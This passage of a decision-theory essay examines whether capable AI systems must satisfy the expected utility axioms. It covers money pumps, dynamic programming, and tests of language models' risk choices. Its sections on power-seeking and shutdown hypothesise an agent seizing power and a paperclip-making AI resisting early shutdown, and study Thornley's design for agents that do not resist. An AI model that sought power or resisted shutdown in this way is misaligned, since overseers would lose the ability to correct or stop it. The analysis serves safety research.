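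EJT blocks the argument with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. Someone who follows it can safely go on at the third offer, because having refused Oslo, they will not accept Oslo less a fee. If an agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and reasons backward, the policy never makes it act against a preference. One reader pointed out that the policy is foolish when someone turns down a prize for a gamble and loses, because they should still accept a slightly smaller version of the prize. EJT then limited the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the option was turned down.

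The policy does not protect Rhoda. In the Independence Money Pump, the only thing she turns down before the draw is $1 million less the fee, and she later swaps her million for a gamble she prefers to that amount. The limited version does not apply, because the draw has already taken place. This is why the argument is weaker for completeness than for independence. An agent with incomplete preferences can stick to a plan by choosing between options it does not rank, but an agent that violates independence has to give up the gamble, which it would prefer if it considered only what can still happen.

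Yudkowsky replied to the post that a trader could use any missing comparison to complete a cycle of trades, since the agent would have no reason to object. EJT answered that an agent following the policy would avoid this. Yudkowsky then compared such agents to rocks, which nobody can exploit because they want nothing, and asked for an example of something powerful that neither maximizes expected utility nor chooses dominated strategies. Another reader objected that, from the outside, an agent following the policy seems to complete its preferences as it makes choices. EJT agreed that after enough varied choices the agent must act as if its preferences were complete, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen.

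Thornley also suggests that the money pumps for the other axioms fail without completeness, because Gustafsson assumes completeness in defending them. This is overstated for independence, where only the extension to the strong version of the axiom needs completeness. The suggestion is more plausible for transitivity, since Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the success of the standard pump depends on whether rational preferences can be incomplete or merely indeterminate.

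Gustafsson offers only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Someone who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar would rather have two bars less a crumb than two whole bars with a one-in-a-trillion chance of death. They would give up the same crumb however small the chance, but they get some safety in return, so this is not a sure loss. A forecaster can drop the continuity assumption and lose little, because a system that satisfies completeness, transitivity and the biconditional version of independence still compares expected utilities, although it may use several of them in strict order of priority.

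### Who would exploit an AI

Step 1 is also open to doubt. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is skeptical that optimization will remove every departure from expected utility, and cites Thornley and the philosopher Adam Bales as critics of the argument.

An AI can lose to a money pump only if it meets a trader who knows its preferences, wants to exploit them and can make the right offers. To exploit Rhoda, the trader must also control a lottery and interrupt it at the right moment. Someone who wanted an AI's money could instead use fraud, threats or better information, and satisfying the axioms would not protect the AI from these.

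Cyclic preferences can harm an agent even when no trader exploits them. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time in taxis. The closest equivalent for an agent that violates independence is declining free information, which also requires no adversary. This loss is probably more common than a money pump, but it is smaller and harder to notice than the repeated taxi rides.

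Many exploitable organizations have also survived competition. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even if every member has transitive preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, their three-member board has the same problem as the coffee drinker. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because they rarely lose much from such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

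Satisfying the axioms also has drawbacks. Exact expected utility maximization is computationally intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, and the effort of removing inconsistencies could instead go into, say, improving financial forecasts. An AI that designs its own successor has another reason to hesitate, because the successor may pursue things the AI does not want.

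Rhoda's preferences show how large this loss can be. Suppose she is an AI and considers building a successor that maximizes expected utility. If the successor has her utilities, it will choose L2 over L1, which loses 0.0099 by her standards. If it values $1 million highly enough to choose L1, it will also choose L3 over L4, which loses 0.0079. Even in the Independence Money Pump, a successor with her utilities does worse by her standards than she does. It refuses the fee, accepts the swap and ends up with L2, which is worth 0.9901 to her. She pays the fee only when that leaves her with more than 0.9901.

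The successor that chooses L1 and L3 would keep the million when it faces the money pump, without paying the trader. If the trader's fee is 0.005 and we count each choice separately, Rhoda gains from building this successor only if such traders appear more than about 1.6 times as often as choices between L3 and L4. A successor that has Rhoda's preferences and sticks to its plans avoids both losses, so an AI like Rhoda has more reason to make its successor resolute than to make it satisfy independence.

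### Situations that never arise

Gustafsson's premise of preferential invulnerability may be a sound principle of rationality, but it does not support forecasts of how AI systems will behave. Losses can remove a disposition only if it sometimes causes them. An AI that trades in financial markets might learn to treat gambles over money consistently and still make the Allais choices when allocating hospital beds. Or it might apply one simple rule everywhere, because a single rule is easier to learn or compute than many. In that case, the result depends on simplicity as well as the threat of exploitation.

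Yudkowsky's essay grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and makes the weaker claim that if humans cannot see a powerful AI trading in circles, it will look to them as if it has consistent preferences. This does not follow for independence. A resolute version of Rhoda never pays for something she could have kept for free, but anyone who offers her the Allais choices will see her take L1 and L4. If an AI has no visible losses, that is evidence that it either satisfies independence or follows its plans, but it does not show which.

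A weaker argument survives these objections. Pressure to avoid losses should make capable systems more like expected utility maximizers than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet and against opponents who can exploit them. One can then add continuity as a simplifying assumption. But even this conclusion predicts little until someone specifies what the system's utilities depend on. Current training methods, or a tendency of learned goals to be simple, might provide evidence about that. Forecasters who know that much about a system's goals may learn more from the goals themselves than from the claim that the system maximizes expected utility.

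### What power-seeking requires

The most worrying predictions concern power. If having more resources and options makes a wide range of goals easier to achieve, a capable system will tend to seek more of both, whatever it ultimately wants. Tarsney formalizes this idea mathematically and assumes from the start that the agent maximizes expected utility, which the paper calls a "substantive assumption".

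In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a finite decision tree. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible utility functions and gives zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. The agent is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the more powerful position extends the available lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival is a typical case, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, which a surviving agent could usually also get by doing nothing.

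For a resolute agent, much of this holds without independence. If the agent's ranking is complete and transitive, adding lotteries to a set cannot make the best available lottery worse. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, it contains a lottery that stochastically dominates the best lottery in the smaller set, so any agent that respects dominance and is not indifferent among all outcomes prefers the larger set.

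For a sophisticated agent, the result can fail. If the trader in the Independence Money Pump charged no fee, Rhoda would have more power in Tarsney's sense by keeping the later swap open, since she could still end up with the sure million. But she foresees that she would swap, so she gives up that power. Tarsney also treats gathering information as a form of power-seeking, using an argument close to Good's theorem. That argument fails for Rhoda for the same reason.

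An agent with absolute power, however, can bring about any outcome for certain, so it can choose the one it likes best. It would make the same choice before and after any draw, so violating independence makes no difference. Any agent that has a best outcome and respects dominance will find absolute power at least as good as any other position. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive to an expected utility maximizer, and this result extends to other agents whose V is continuous.

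How much an agent will risk for power depends on its attitude to risk. Suppose a successful attempt to gain power would give it utility 1, a failed attempt 0, and no attempt 0.7. An expected utility maximizer makes the attempt if the chance of success is above 70%. With R(p) = p² the threshold is about 84%, and with R(p) = √p it is 49%. An agent that gives infinite weight to the worst outcome never makes the attempt if there is any chance of failure.

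| Prediction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The system never makes the Allais choices | Independence over money |
| It never pays to avoid information or options | Independence or resolute choice |
| It prefers absolute power if power costs nothing | A best outcome and respect for dominance |
| It takes a particular risk to gain power | The form of V, including any weighting of probabilities |
| It cares when humans shut it down | A preference between longer and shorter operation |

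Even if an agent maximizes expected utility, considerations of power often don't determine what it will choose. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the others values these positions at 1 and 5/6, so it chooses the first. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the others values them at 1/3 and 1/2, so it chooses the second. Tarsney concludes that the argument from power is most informative about systems with a good chance of nearly absolute power, and may reveal little about systems in a world of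 many competing powers.

### Violating an axiom on purpose

If a system can be capable without satisfying every axiom, designers can choose which one to give up. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes giving up completeness so that AI systems will not resist shutdown. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent about when humans shut it down. Even if it is indifferent, a slight improvement to the longer or the shorter course of events gives it a reason to resist or seek shutdown, respectively.

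Thornley's agents have preferences only between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time. They choose at random when the lengths differ, and improving either option never changes this. Together with some further conditions, this implies that the agents maximize expected utility while ignoring how their actions change the probabilities of different lengths. They act as if they were certain that they could not affect when they are shut down.

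Suppose an AI is designed to make paperclips. It will make 5 if humans shut it down early and 100 if they shut it down late, and the two are equally likely. By giving up one paperclip, it can raise the chance of late shutdown to 95%. An ordinary expected utility maximizer resists early shutdown in this way because doing so raises the expected number of paperclips from 52.5 to about 94.3. Thornley's agent compares the outcomes separately for each shutdown time. Resisting would leave it with 4 paperclips instead of 5 if shutdown is early and 99 instead of 100 if it is late, so it does not resist. It can still be useful because it works as hard as it can in whatever time it has.

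Such an agent might face a money pump that exploits its incomplete preferences. Thornley argues that it need not complete them as a precaution, because designers can train it to choose resolutely, whether or not philosophers consider that rational. The same argument could be made for an AI that violates independence.

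## How planning and learning algorithms depend on independence

Designers can choose which axiom an AI system gives up only if they have algorithms that work without it. The standard algorithms come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. The sum of these rewards is called the return. The usual aim is to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return. If the designers know how likely each action is to lead to each next state and reward, they can use dynamic programming, which works backward from the last step. It finds the best action in each state and records its value, then uses these values to find the best actions one step earlier. With ten states, two actions and 20 steps, it makes 200 comparisons instead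 of searching through 2²⁰⁰ policies. Q-learning and many other algorithms estimate the same values from experience.

### Why planning backward needs independence

Dynamic programming chooses an action in each state without taking into account what would have happened in the others. This works for expected return, because an expectation is a sum with a separate term for each branch. It fails for Rhoda, the agent with R(p) = p². In the Independence Money Pump, the algorithm starts at node 4 and records the swap, so it never evaluates her best plan, which is to refuse both offers. Dynamic programming therefore gives Rhoda the choices of a sophisticated agent.

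*Folding Back in Decision Tree Analysis* (Sarin and Wakker, 1994) derives independence from this way of planning with few assumptions. Suppose an ice-cream vendor's profit depends on whether the weather is warm or cold and whether the crowd is big or small. Folding back means replacing each later gamble with the sure amount that the vendor considers equally good. If the vendor can fold back with the weather settled first, the profits in warm weather can be evaluated separately from those in cold weather. If the vendor can also fold back with the crowd settled first, the same holds for big and small crowds. If both orders must give the same ranking, a theorem of the economist W. M. Gorman implies that the vendor can evaluate every combination of weather and crowd separately, which is the sure-thing principle.

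The argument assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous and always favour more profit, but it does not assume known probabilities or the reduction of compound lotteries. Segal's stage-by-stage evaluation therefore has to give up more than reduction, and a program that used it could make different decisions depending on whether its programmer listed the weather or the crowd first. Machina's proposal avoids this dependence on order, but Sarin and Wakker point out that it rules out folding back, because the value of one branch depends on the others.

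### What backward planning can optimize

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) determines which objectives dynamic programming can optimize exactly when there are finitely many steps and the state does not record past rewards. The algorithm may store the whole probability distribution of the return from each state instead of only its mean, as in distributional reinforcement learning. Even then, an objective must meet two conditions. It must satisfy a form of independence, because the next state is uncertain and the distribution of the return is therefore a mixture over possible next states. Adding the same amount to every outcome of two lotteries must also not reverse the preference between them, because the algorithm chooses without knowing how much reward the agent already has.

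A square-root utility function fails the second condition. Suppose the last choice is between $40 for certain and an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that has earned nothing prefers the $40, which has a utility of 6.3, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 5. An agent that has already earned $1,000 prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is now 32.39 and the utility of taking the $40 is 32.25. Dynamic programming can record only one of these choices for the state.

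Marthe and colleagues prove that the only continuous objectives that pass are the mean and the exponential utilities,

(1/λ) log E[exp(λG)],

where G is the return, along with any objective that ranks policies in the same way. The agent is averse to risk if λ is negative and seeks it if λ is positive. These objectives work because a reward c already received multiplies exp(λG) by the constant exp(λc), which does not affect the choice. Storing whole distributions adds nothing to what ordinary dynamic programming can optimize. It does help to evaluate a fixed policy, since one can approximate the distribution of returns and read off, say, the average of the worst 10%.

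### Adding the reward so far

One remedy is to include the accumulated reward in the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this quantity the stock and let the designer choose its starting value. An agent that earns 1 for each apple, starts with a stock of −3 and tries to finish with a stock as close to zero as possible will collect exactly three apples.

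The stock removes the condition about adding a constant, but not the one about mixtures. Ávila Pires and colleagues call the remaining condition indifference to mixtures. Suppose that for every state in which the agent might start, one return distribution is at least as good as another. Then the first must still be at least as good when the starting state is random. For two states, in the notation used earlier, this amounts to

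if X ≿ Y, then XpZ ≿ YpZ.

This is half of the biconditional version of independence. The table shows how it compares with the three versions introduced at the start:

| Condition | Can mixing reverse a strict preference? | Can it turn one into a tie? | Can it break a tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak strict-preference version | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to mixtures | No | Yes | No |
| Strong strict-preference version | No | No | Only if continuity fails |
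| Biconditional version | No | No | No |

Every expected utility satisfies indifference to mixtures, so dynamic programming can maximize the expectation of any utility function of the return when the state includes the stock, the number of steps is finite, and later rewards are not discounted. Indifference to mixtures is also necessary. For any objective that violates it, Ávila Pires and colleagues construct a decision problem in which choosing greedily does worse than the best policy, even with an optimal plan for all later steps.

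Some objectives that are not expected utilities also satisfy the condition. One treats every policy with a chance of a negative return as equally unacceptable and every other policy as equally good. It violates independence because it ranks a sure gain above a sure loss, but ranks the two equally once each is mixed with a chance of another loss. Dynamic programming can still handle it, since the algorithm only has to record, for each state and stock, whether the agent can rule out a negative total.

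This exception is narrow. The rule ignores stochastic dominance, since it treats a 1% chance of a loss as no better than a certain loss. The condition also rules out the Allais choices. If a sure million is at least as good as the 10/11 chance of $5 million, then L3 must be at least as good as L4. If the gamble is at least as good as the sure million, then L2 must be at least as good as L1.

### Objectives that need a search over utility functions

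An objective that fails the condition may still be within reach. Conditional value-at-risk is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases, which makes it a rank-dependent rule with linear utility. With τ = ½, it ranks a sure 0 above an even chance of −1 or 2, by 0 to −1. If each is mixed equally with a sure 2, it ranks them the other way, by 0 to 0.5. But conditional value-at-risk also equals the highest value, over all targets c, of

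c − (1/τ) × (expected shortfall of the return below c).

For a fixed c, this is an expected utility, so one can solve the problem for many values of c and keep the best solution. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that a fine enough grid of values comes as close to the optimum as desired. While carrying out the policy, the agent only has to minimize its expected shortfall below the chosen target. It stays consistent as long as it does not choose a new target partway through.

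Because Rhoda's R is convex, her V is a convex function of the probabilities, and every such function is the maximum of a set of linear ones. So the best plan for Rhoda in any single problem is also the best plan for some expected utility maximizer. In the choice between L1 and L2, for example, she chooses like someone who assigns −1 to winning nothing and 1 to either prize. Her violation of independence appears only when her choices in different problems are compared, because a different utility function fits each problem. Finding the right function may take a long search when there are many outcomes.

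### Discounting and infinite horizons

Many algorithms assume that the agent continues forever and multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is below 1. In this setting, Ávila Pires and colleagues need two further conditions to guarantee that their method works. Multiplying all returns by γ must not reverse a preference, and small changes in returns must change the objective at most proportionally. They prove that any objective that satisfies the second condition and is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility.

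They do not know whether the last condition is necessary, so it remains open whether dynamic programming can optimize anything other than expected utility in this setting. Some form of continuity seems to be needed. Suppose an agent can work for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0 at each step, and cares only about whether its total is above zero. If it will work later, waiting now does not affect whether it meets that goal. The same reasoning applies at every step, so the algorithm can produce a policy of always waiting, which ends with a total of zero.

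### The axioms behind a reward signal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what this assumes. They represent a goal as preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories (sequences of observations and actions). If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the resulting change in utility, though this reward may depend on the whole history so far.

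Preferences can be represented by a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action if and only if they satisfy the four original axioms, including independence, and a fifth. The fifth axiom requires that putting the same step t before any two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which is the same for all histories. The utility of step t followed by history h is then r(t) + γ(t)u(h), which is the form that dynamic programming uses.

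Some goals that designers often adopt violate independence, such as maximizing one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a factory's controller must maximize profit while keeping average emissions at or below 10. It prefers plan A, with a profit of 5 and emissions of 10, to plan B, with a profit of 20 and emissions of 16. If each plan has only a half chance of going ahead, and otherwise the factory stands idle, the average emissions are 5 and 8. Both plans are now allowed, so the controller prefers B for its higher profit. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such constraints can violate independence.

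They also consider an agent penalized for the variance of its return. The agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1, so with a large penalty it should choose the one that brings the total to 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state. But a variance penalty also violates independence. With a penalty of three times the variance, the agent prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0, but prefers a sure 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Adding memory does not remove this violation, and Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that even a reward that depends on the stock cannot reproduce an objective that is not an expected utility.

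Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem to the designer's preferences as well as the agent's. If a designer would make the Allais choices on a system's behalf, no single reward function can express those preferences across all environments. A designer who knows the environment may still find a reward function that leads to the right policy there.

### AIXI with missing probabilities

Other designs drop the assumption that the agent has a definite probability for everything. One starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximizes expected reward. Some of its hypotheses stop making predictions partway, so the probabilities of the next observations add up to less than 1. Researchers have often treated the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies.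 In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next. They compute values with a Choquet integral, the rule behind Schmeidler's theory. In this setting, that means assuming the worst possible continuation.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or try for 2, with a 50% chance on each attempt that predictions stop. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking 1 is worth 1. Always trying for 2 is worth only 2/3 if the missing probability means death. But if it means ignorance and every possible reward is at least 1, the worst continuation gives 1 per step, and the value is 4/3. The best action therefore depends on which reading is used. If the lowest possible reward is 0, both readings give the same values.

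This is only a partial break with independence. Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value is also an ordinary expected utility if "predictions stop here" counts as an outcome with the utility of the worst continuation. The earlier Choquet agent for Ellsberg's urn also maximises expected utility if "black or yellow, colour unspecified" counts as an outcome with probability 4/9. The expected-utility form also explains why a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal later. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating missing probabilities as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst.

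### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, makes fuller use of unknown probabilities. An agent cannot hold an exact model of a world that contains itself and others just as complex, so its hypotheses may be sets of probability distributions, called credal sets. For example, under one hypothesis, every second bit in a sequence might come from a fair coin, with the other bits left unspecified. The agent maximizes its expected utility in the worst case that a hypothesis allows, as in maxmin expected utility. It uses this pessimistic rule because the rule yields guarantees. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true and the class of hypotheses is learnable, the agent eventually does at least as well as the worst-case value it could secure under that hypothesis.

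Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, develop the learning theory. Each hypothesis in one of their classes makes a prediction about only one recommended action in each state, namely that the reward plus some function of the next state will average at least a certain amount. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) studies a simpler setting, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options against an adversary. In that paper, a learner is statistically efficient if its average loss per round, relative to the benchmark, shrinks towards zero. Computational efficiency also requires a running time that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds.

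An agent that updates each distribution in its credal set separately can abandon its own plans. Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, with an unknown number B of black balls. The agent wins $100 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it is not, the agent is told so and then bets on red or black, again to win $100. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning, while planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to bet on black. Once it learns that the ball is not yellow, the chance of red is 30/(30 + B), which is at least 1/3, but the chance of black could be 0, so it switches to red.

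The infra-Bayesian rule prevents this by keeping, for each distribution, the original probabilities of the remaining outcomes, without rescaling them to add up to 1, and the value that the agent expected from the outcomes now ruled out. A bet on black is then worth B/90 + (60 − B)/90, which is 2/3 for every B. A bet on red is worth 30/90 + (60 − B)/90, which could be as low as 1/3, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. If yellow had paid nothing, the second term would be missing from both sums and the agent would bet on red, as it would have planned.

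These are the Ellsberg choices made in stages. The agent avoids changing its mind by giving up decision-tree separability, as Machina recommended, and the rule supplies the record of past risks that this requires. But like other maxmin agents, an infra-Bayesian agent maximizes expected utility when it knows all the probabilities. Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI does too, so neither would make the Allais choices.

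### Whether training selects for independence

Designers have a practical reason to prefer objectives that satisfy independence. Dynamic programming and Q-learning rely on independence, and according to Marthe and colleagues, adding the accumulated reward to the state requires much more computation. But designers can avoid planning backward by using policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters of a whole policy, usually a neural network, to improve its overall score. With a fixed list of outcomes and a smooth V, a small adjustment has the same effect on V as on the expectation of Machina's local utility function. So an algorithm can make ordinary expected-utility updates and recompute the utilities as the policy changes.

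Suppose designers train a network this way on Rhoda's V in the money pump. The network always refuses the fee and swaps at node 4 with probability q. The score is

V = (1 − 0.01q)² + (0.1q)²,

which falls as q rises, until q reaches about 0.99. Starting from q = 0.5, training lowers q to 0, and the network learns to keep the million. It becomes a resolute agent and scores 1, while backward planning would have scored 0.9901. (If q started above 0.99, training would raise it to 1 and get stuck there.) Estimating the score is not hard either. Since Rhoda values a lottery at the average of the worse of two independent draws, designers could run episodes in pairs and count only the worse result of each pair.

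Designers sometimes have good reason to maximize something other than expected return. In a search for new algorithms or proofs, one excellent result matters more than a good average, because bad attempts can be thrown away. Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore also study maximizing the average of the best results, and compare this with the optimism that Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor used to find faster ways to multiply matrices. Other researchers have trained deep learning agents on rank-dependent objectives without a guarantee of finding the best policy. Marthe and colleagues report that this sometimes produces higher expected returns and faster learning, perhaps because it changes how the agents explore.

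A trained system also may not come to prefer what its training objective specifies. Training rewards behaviour in the situations that arise during training, and different preferences can lead to the same behaviour in those situations. Rhoda and an expected utility maximizer with her utilities both choose L4 over L3, and they differ only when a sure million is available. If training offered only choices like the one between L3 and L4, both would earn the same reward, even if the designers had set out to maximize expected utility.

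## What tests of language models show about independence

Rhoda and an expected utility maximizer often make the same choices, so a test of independence is informative only if it includes choices where they would differ. Since 2023, researchers have tested large language models on the axioms of expected utility theory. The newer models often choose like maximizers of expected money, but few of the tests could have detected an agent like Rhoda.

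### Tests of the four axioms

In an early test, reported in *A Pilot Evaluation of ChatGPT and DALL-E 2* (2023), researchers told ChatGPT that they preferred a watch to an egg. They then asked whether they should take a bet with even chances of the watch and a computer or one with even chances of the egg and a computer. ChatGPT recommended the first bet, as independence requires. But this shows only that it could apply the axiom to someone else's preferences.

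In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. For completeness, they asked each question twice, with the options in a different order the second time, and counted a changed answer or a refusal to compare as a violation. For transitivity, they asked about every pair in a set of three options. For continuity, the model chose between a sure $20 and a lottery that pays $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. As p rose from 0 to 100%, its answer should have switched only once.

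For independence, they checked whether a model ranked two lotteries the same way after both were mixed with a third. In their example, the prompt tells the model to maximize its monetary gain and offers two options:

- a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

Tak and colleagues plot compliance with each axiom separately. Models that write out their reasoning before answering consistently scored higher than models that answer immediately, across model families and sizes. Prompts that asked a model to act out an emotion modestly lowered its overall score.

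However, the independence example is very easy because the first lottery stochastically dominates the second, so Rhoda would choose the first too. If her utility is linear in money, she would also pass the continuity test, switching once at about 71%, where a maximizer of expected money switches at 50%. A model that fails such questions has probably misread them or ignored the instruction, which is a different problem from having Allais preferences. Answers can also be hard to interpret because a model may not treat the question as one about its own preferences. When offered $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that an AI cannot receive money, and went back and forth between "Indifferent" and the $30.

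### Conditions that resemble independence

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave 12 models menus of investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. Each model had to answer with a single token, the smallest unit of text it produces, so it could not reason first. The models did almost perfectly on transitivity, continuity and choosing investments that were better in both respects. They did worst on the "independence of irrelevant alternatives" and on the condition that moving an option within the menu should not change its value.

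The second condition concerns menus rather than mixtures, despite its name. It requires that adding an option leave the relative chances of choosing the others unchanged. Suppose a model picks A three times as often as B. If the tester adds C and the model picks it 20% of the time, the model should pick A 60% of the time and B 20%. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a clearly worse investment could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two over the other. Rhoda satisfies this condition because the value she gives a lottery does not depend on the other options. A model could also violate the condition while satisfying the von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom in every choice between two lotteries.

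Tests with budgets have a similar limitation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 out of 1. But a perfect score requires only that the model maximize some increasing function of what it buys, which Rhoda also does.

Andrews recommends a stricter test based on a theorem by Echenique and Saito, which states exactly when a finite set of investment choices fits one set of probabilities and one concave utility function. Suppose a model has $100 to spend on two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. Rain tickets cost 60 cents and dry tickets 40 cents, and the model buys slightly more rain tickets. Later it has only $10, the prices are reversed, and it buys slightly more dry tickets.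 It could be maximizing some function of the two quantities. But a risk-averse expected utility maximizer would make the first choice only if it thought rain at least 60% likely, and the second only if it thought rain at most 40% likely. Andrews adds that passing the test would not make a model's goals good, because its probabilities and utilities both "could be terrible".

### Comparing lotteries with their outcomes

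In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing independence itself. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. From the answers, they estimated a utility for each outcome, with a larger gap between two outcomes the more consistently a model chose one over the other. They also estimated utilities for lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each with the probability-weighted average utility of the lottery's outcomes.

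The average difference was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same was true when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the individual candidates.

This test could detect Rhoda's violation of independence, because she values an even chance of utility 0 or 1 at 0.25 and the test would compare this with 0.5. The result is therefore evidence that more capable models come closer to satisfying independence. But an average difference can hide violations that arise only with small probabilities, as in the Allais choices. It can also overstate violations, because the estimated utilities reflect how consistently a model chooses, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities reflect which gambles it would accept. An agent can satisfy independence exactly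 and still fail the test if these two scales differ.

### Estimating how models weight probabilities

Other researchers have fitted formulas from prospect theory to models' choices. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) explains that, for the two-prize lotteries it considers, the modern version of the theory is a special case of rank-dependent utility. Nonlinear probability weighting would therefore suggest that a model violates independence.

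Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. They presented the gambles in several versions, either stating the probabilities or listing 20 or 100 past results, and asked each model ten times per version. Among the leading models, the choices of reasoning models correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes expected money. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and 0.14 for people. Comparisons of related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference.

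They also estimated a number γ for each model. A value of 1 means the model does not distort probabilities, and a value below 1 means it gives extra weight to small probabilities.

| Who chose | γ with stated probabilities | γ with past results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.16 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| People | 0.79 | 0.92 |

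These numbers provide little evidence about independence. When probabilities are stated, the formula fits GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-7B-Think almost perfectly, but with opposite distortions. Three pairs of gambles are too few to determine γ, and Ge and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as precise.

Many tests also offer only a choice between a sure amount and a chance of one prize, which can fail to reveal a violation of independence. An expected utility maximizer whose utility is the square root of money values a chance p of winning G dollars at p²G dollars. An agent with R(p) = p² and utility linear in money violates independence but values the gamble at the same amount. Telling the two agents apart requires gambles with more prizes, or pairs of choices like Allais's, which differ only in a part that both options share.

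Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models to choose between sure amounts and even chances of gaining or losing up to £12, simulating 30 participants per model in each condition. Five models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Prospect theory fitted best for eight of the nine, but this is not evidence against independence. Every outcome of a gamble had a probability of one half, so the data cannot show how decision weights vary with probability, and an expected utility maximizer can also value gains and losses differently.

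Studies with other tasks have produced conflicting results. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) reports that prospect theory does not describe every model, though it fits larger ones better. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), every model distorted probabilities more than people did, treating likely events as even more likely. None of these studies fits a betweenness theory, such as Gul's theory of disappointment aversion, to the models' choices.

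Sometimes no theory of risk attitudes explains the answers. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra toss. The expected prize is infinite, but people offer only small amounts to play. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for their highest bid, 30 times each at a setting that makes answers somewhat random. The median was $10, which looks like human caution. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 models bid close to its expected value of $21. The limit can only reduce the prize, so the original game is at least as good however the coin lands. Yet more than ten models must have bid more for the limited game. This violates dominance, which Rhoda and nearly all the agents in the earlier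 sections respect.

### Random answers and missing preferences

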